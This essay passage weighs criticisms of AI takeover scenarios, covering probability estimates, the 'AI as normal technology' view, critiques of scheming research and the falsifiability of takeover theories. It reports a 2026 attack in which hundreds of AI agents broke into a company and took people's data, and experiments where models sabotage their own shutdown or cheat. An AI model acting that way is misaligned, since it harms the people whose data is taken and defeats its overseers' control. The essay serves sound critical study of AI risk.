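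Turning Carlsmith's estimate into one for slavery would require a seventh step, that people are kept alive to work. Multiplying by another probability can't raise the figure, so the result can't exceed his 5 per cent. If one such catastrophe in twenty left people in forced labour, the result would be about 0.26 per cent. If half of them did, it would be 2.6 per cent. The same applies to a seventh step in which the AI overpopulates the world. Carlsmith's steps cover only AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so slavery under human rulers with obedient AI would need a separate calculation.

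### Are the numbers worth anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can predict car crashes from past crashes, and astronomers can use physics to predict an asteroid's path. Forecasters of an AI takeover have neither past cases nor an established theory to work from, so their percentages are personal judgements that look more precise than they are.

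In Jimmys Post's *There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct*, the philosopher Émile Torres makes the related complaint that many AI experts "don't have a good track record" of forecasting their own field. Grace replies that the 2016 edition of her survey did fairly well at predicting milestones. She also thinks the widespread belief that the risk isn't tiny matters more than the exact percentage.

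People who gave low estimates of the danger have made mistakes too. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This error weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent estimate of extinction risk from AI over everyone else's figures, though it doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. Saying that the risk is negligible is also a forecast, and it too has to be made without any past takeovers as evidence.

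### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative, set out in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), is that AI will change the world over decades, through people and institutions that have time to adapt. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting organisations to use those products well as separate stages. The last stage is usually slow. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Where mistakes are dangerous, organisations have reason to move even more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

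They also distinguish what an AI can do from the power it has. A highly capable system can't run a power grid unless somebody connects it to one, and they expect it would first have to prove reliable in less important jobs. People could then control it without being sure of its aims, for instance by limiting its access, monitoring it and installing automatic cut-offs. Control would depend on laws, audits and competent management as much as on the AI's design.

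This is a serious objection to scenarios in which an AI takes over before the world has widely adopted it. But it is less reassuring about AI companies themselves. OpenAI had not intended to release the model behind most of the July attack, so slow adoption elsewhere did not protect Hugging Face. OpenAI was also slow to notice the attack, though better monitoring is exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend.

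The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article with Kokotajlo and two of his AI 2027 co-authors. They agreed that AI able to do everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, so much of their dispute is about whether and when it will arrive.

Other sceptics still doubted in September 2026 that it was close. Melanie Mitchell told CBS News that today's systems are "nowhere near" people's general capabilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought AI would need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human skills. They may be right about general ability, but the July agents only needed to be good at breaking into computers. In October, 69.6 per cent of 103 AI researchers polled by the news site Cybernews said superintelligence would require a technological breakthrough. Alliancy's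 *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the same group still gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century.

### Are researchers reading too much into what models do?

"Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, compares studies of scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Some trainers thought their animals were producing sentences. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that his chimpanzee, Nim, could do this, but he studied the recordings and found that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made.

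Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers who look for scheming in AI risk the same mistakes. They read human motives into ambiguous behaviour, rely on striking anecdotes, and often lack a clear theory of scheming or a control condition. A model told to pursue its goal at all costs may sabotage its own shutdown to preserve itself, or because it is following the instruction. A control group without that instruction would help to distinguish these explanations. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, but they want better experiments.

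Their criticism fits the evidence well. Uuk and colleagues found many of the same weaknesses when they graded studies of loss of control. But the July attack can't be dismissed as an anecdote from an artificial story, because hundreds of agents took part, broke into a real company and obtained people's information. The effect on those people was the same whether or not the agents "wanted" to do it.

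But the objection still applies to explanations of why the agents did it. The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what produced their behaviour. The explanation matters for prevention because, if the agents were pursuing a goal of their own, blocking one route might lead them to look for another, whereas changing the training examples might be enough if they were imitating stories about hackers.

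### Do the scenarios distract from present harms?

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most powerful experiments. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on imaginary digital minds instead of the harms companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Gebru and Torres later argued that the pursuit of human-level AI grew out of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

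The objection is especially strong when the imagined harm is enslavement. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. This wasn't forced labour, and they worked for a company rather than an AI, but someone worried about people working for machines might reasonably start with concern for these workers.

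Critics made similar points after the incidents of 2026. In a November post quoted by Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote, "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists." She also said there was no risk of superintelligence arriving. In the Cybernews poll, 37.9 per cent of the researchers named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, ahead of AI with the wrong aims and of economic and political upheaval.

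In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Among more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. AI researchers also seem able to worry about both. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83 per cent thought that AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with fewer than half for powerful AI with the wrong goals.

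These results don't settle the matter, because attention is easier to share than money or a parliament's time. A safety institute that hires ten people to study rogue agents can't also have them investigate biased hiring software. But some work would serve both purposes. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious AI failures would help people refused a job by biased software as well as people worried about a takeover.

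### Could anything prove the scenarios wrong?

Critics object that the theory of an AI takeover fits every observation, so we can learn nothing from it. People who fear a takeover can call an AI's misbehavior a warning, but if the AI behaves well, they can say that it is hiding its intentions.

Probability theory supplies a test for this. Let H be the claim that present training methods will lead to a takeover, and M the discovery of serious misbehaviour in next year's models. Then

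P(H) = P(M) × P(H | M) + P(not M) × P(H | not M).

Suppose someone gives H a probability of 10 per cent, would raise it to 20 per cent on seeing M, and thinks there is a one in four chance of seeing it. The first term is then 5 per cent. The second must also be 5 per cent, so P(H | not M) is 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7 per cent. If the year passes without serious misbehaviour, this person should therefore become less worried. It would be inconsistent to become more worried whether or not the misbehaviour occurs.

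METR's worry about later models that misbehave much less concerns a different claim, though it may sound like this contradiction. If models stopped cheating openly, there would be less concern that they have bad aims, but perhaps more that they can hide them. Investigators with enough access could test which concern was justified.

Some scenarios are easier to prove wrong than others. AI 2027 gives dates, so readers can soon check whether an AI company finds its best system working against it in 2027. If the forecasters moved the date back every year without becoming less confident, the critics would have a point. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date. They say the end is easier to predict than the path, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules. But we can predict that because people have seen ice melt many times, and nobody has observed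 a superintelligence.

### Forecast, possibility or plan?

How much these criticisms matter depends on how a scenario is used. A forecast has to be likely as well as coherent, so the unreliable estimates and the arguments about slow adoption count heavily against treating any detailed scenario as one. But they don't justify predicting that nothing of the kind will happen.

A scenario can also be used to show that an outcome is possible. Bostrom's example of an AI that paralyses people's faces into smiles shows that a machine could satisfy an instruction and still do something terrible. To refute it, a critic has to find a step that couldn't happen, and pointing to slow adoption or a poor forecasting record doesn't do that. But possibility alone is a weak reason to act. A meteorite could hit your house tonight, but a smoke alarm is still a sensible thing to spend your money on because a fire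 is much more likely.

The third use is planning. A hospital can rehearse for a train crash without predicting one, and the exercise may be worthwhile if it also prepares staff for a fire or a collapsed building. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of preparation, which they call resilience. The criticisms still matter, because a bad choice of scenario wastes effort, and planners who misread a model's behaviour may prepare for the wrong thing. Closer monitoring of AI agents would have helped in July whatever the agents were trying to do, while a plan for rescuing people from an AI's labour camps would be useful only if an AI set up such camps.
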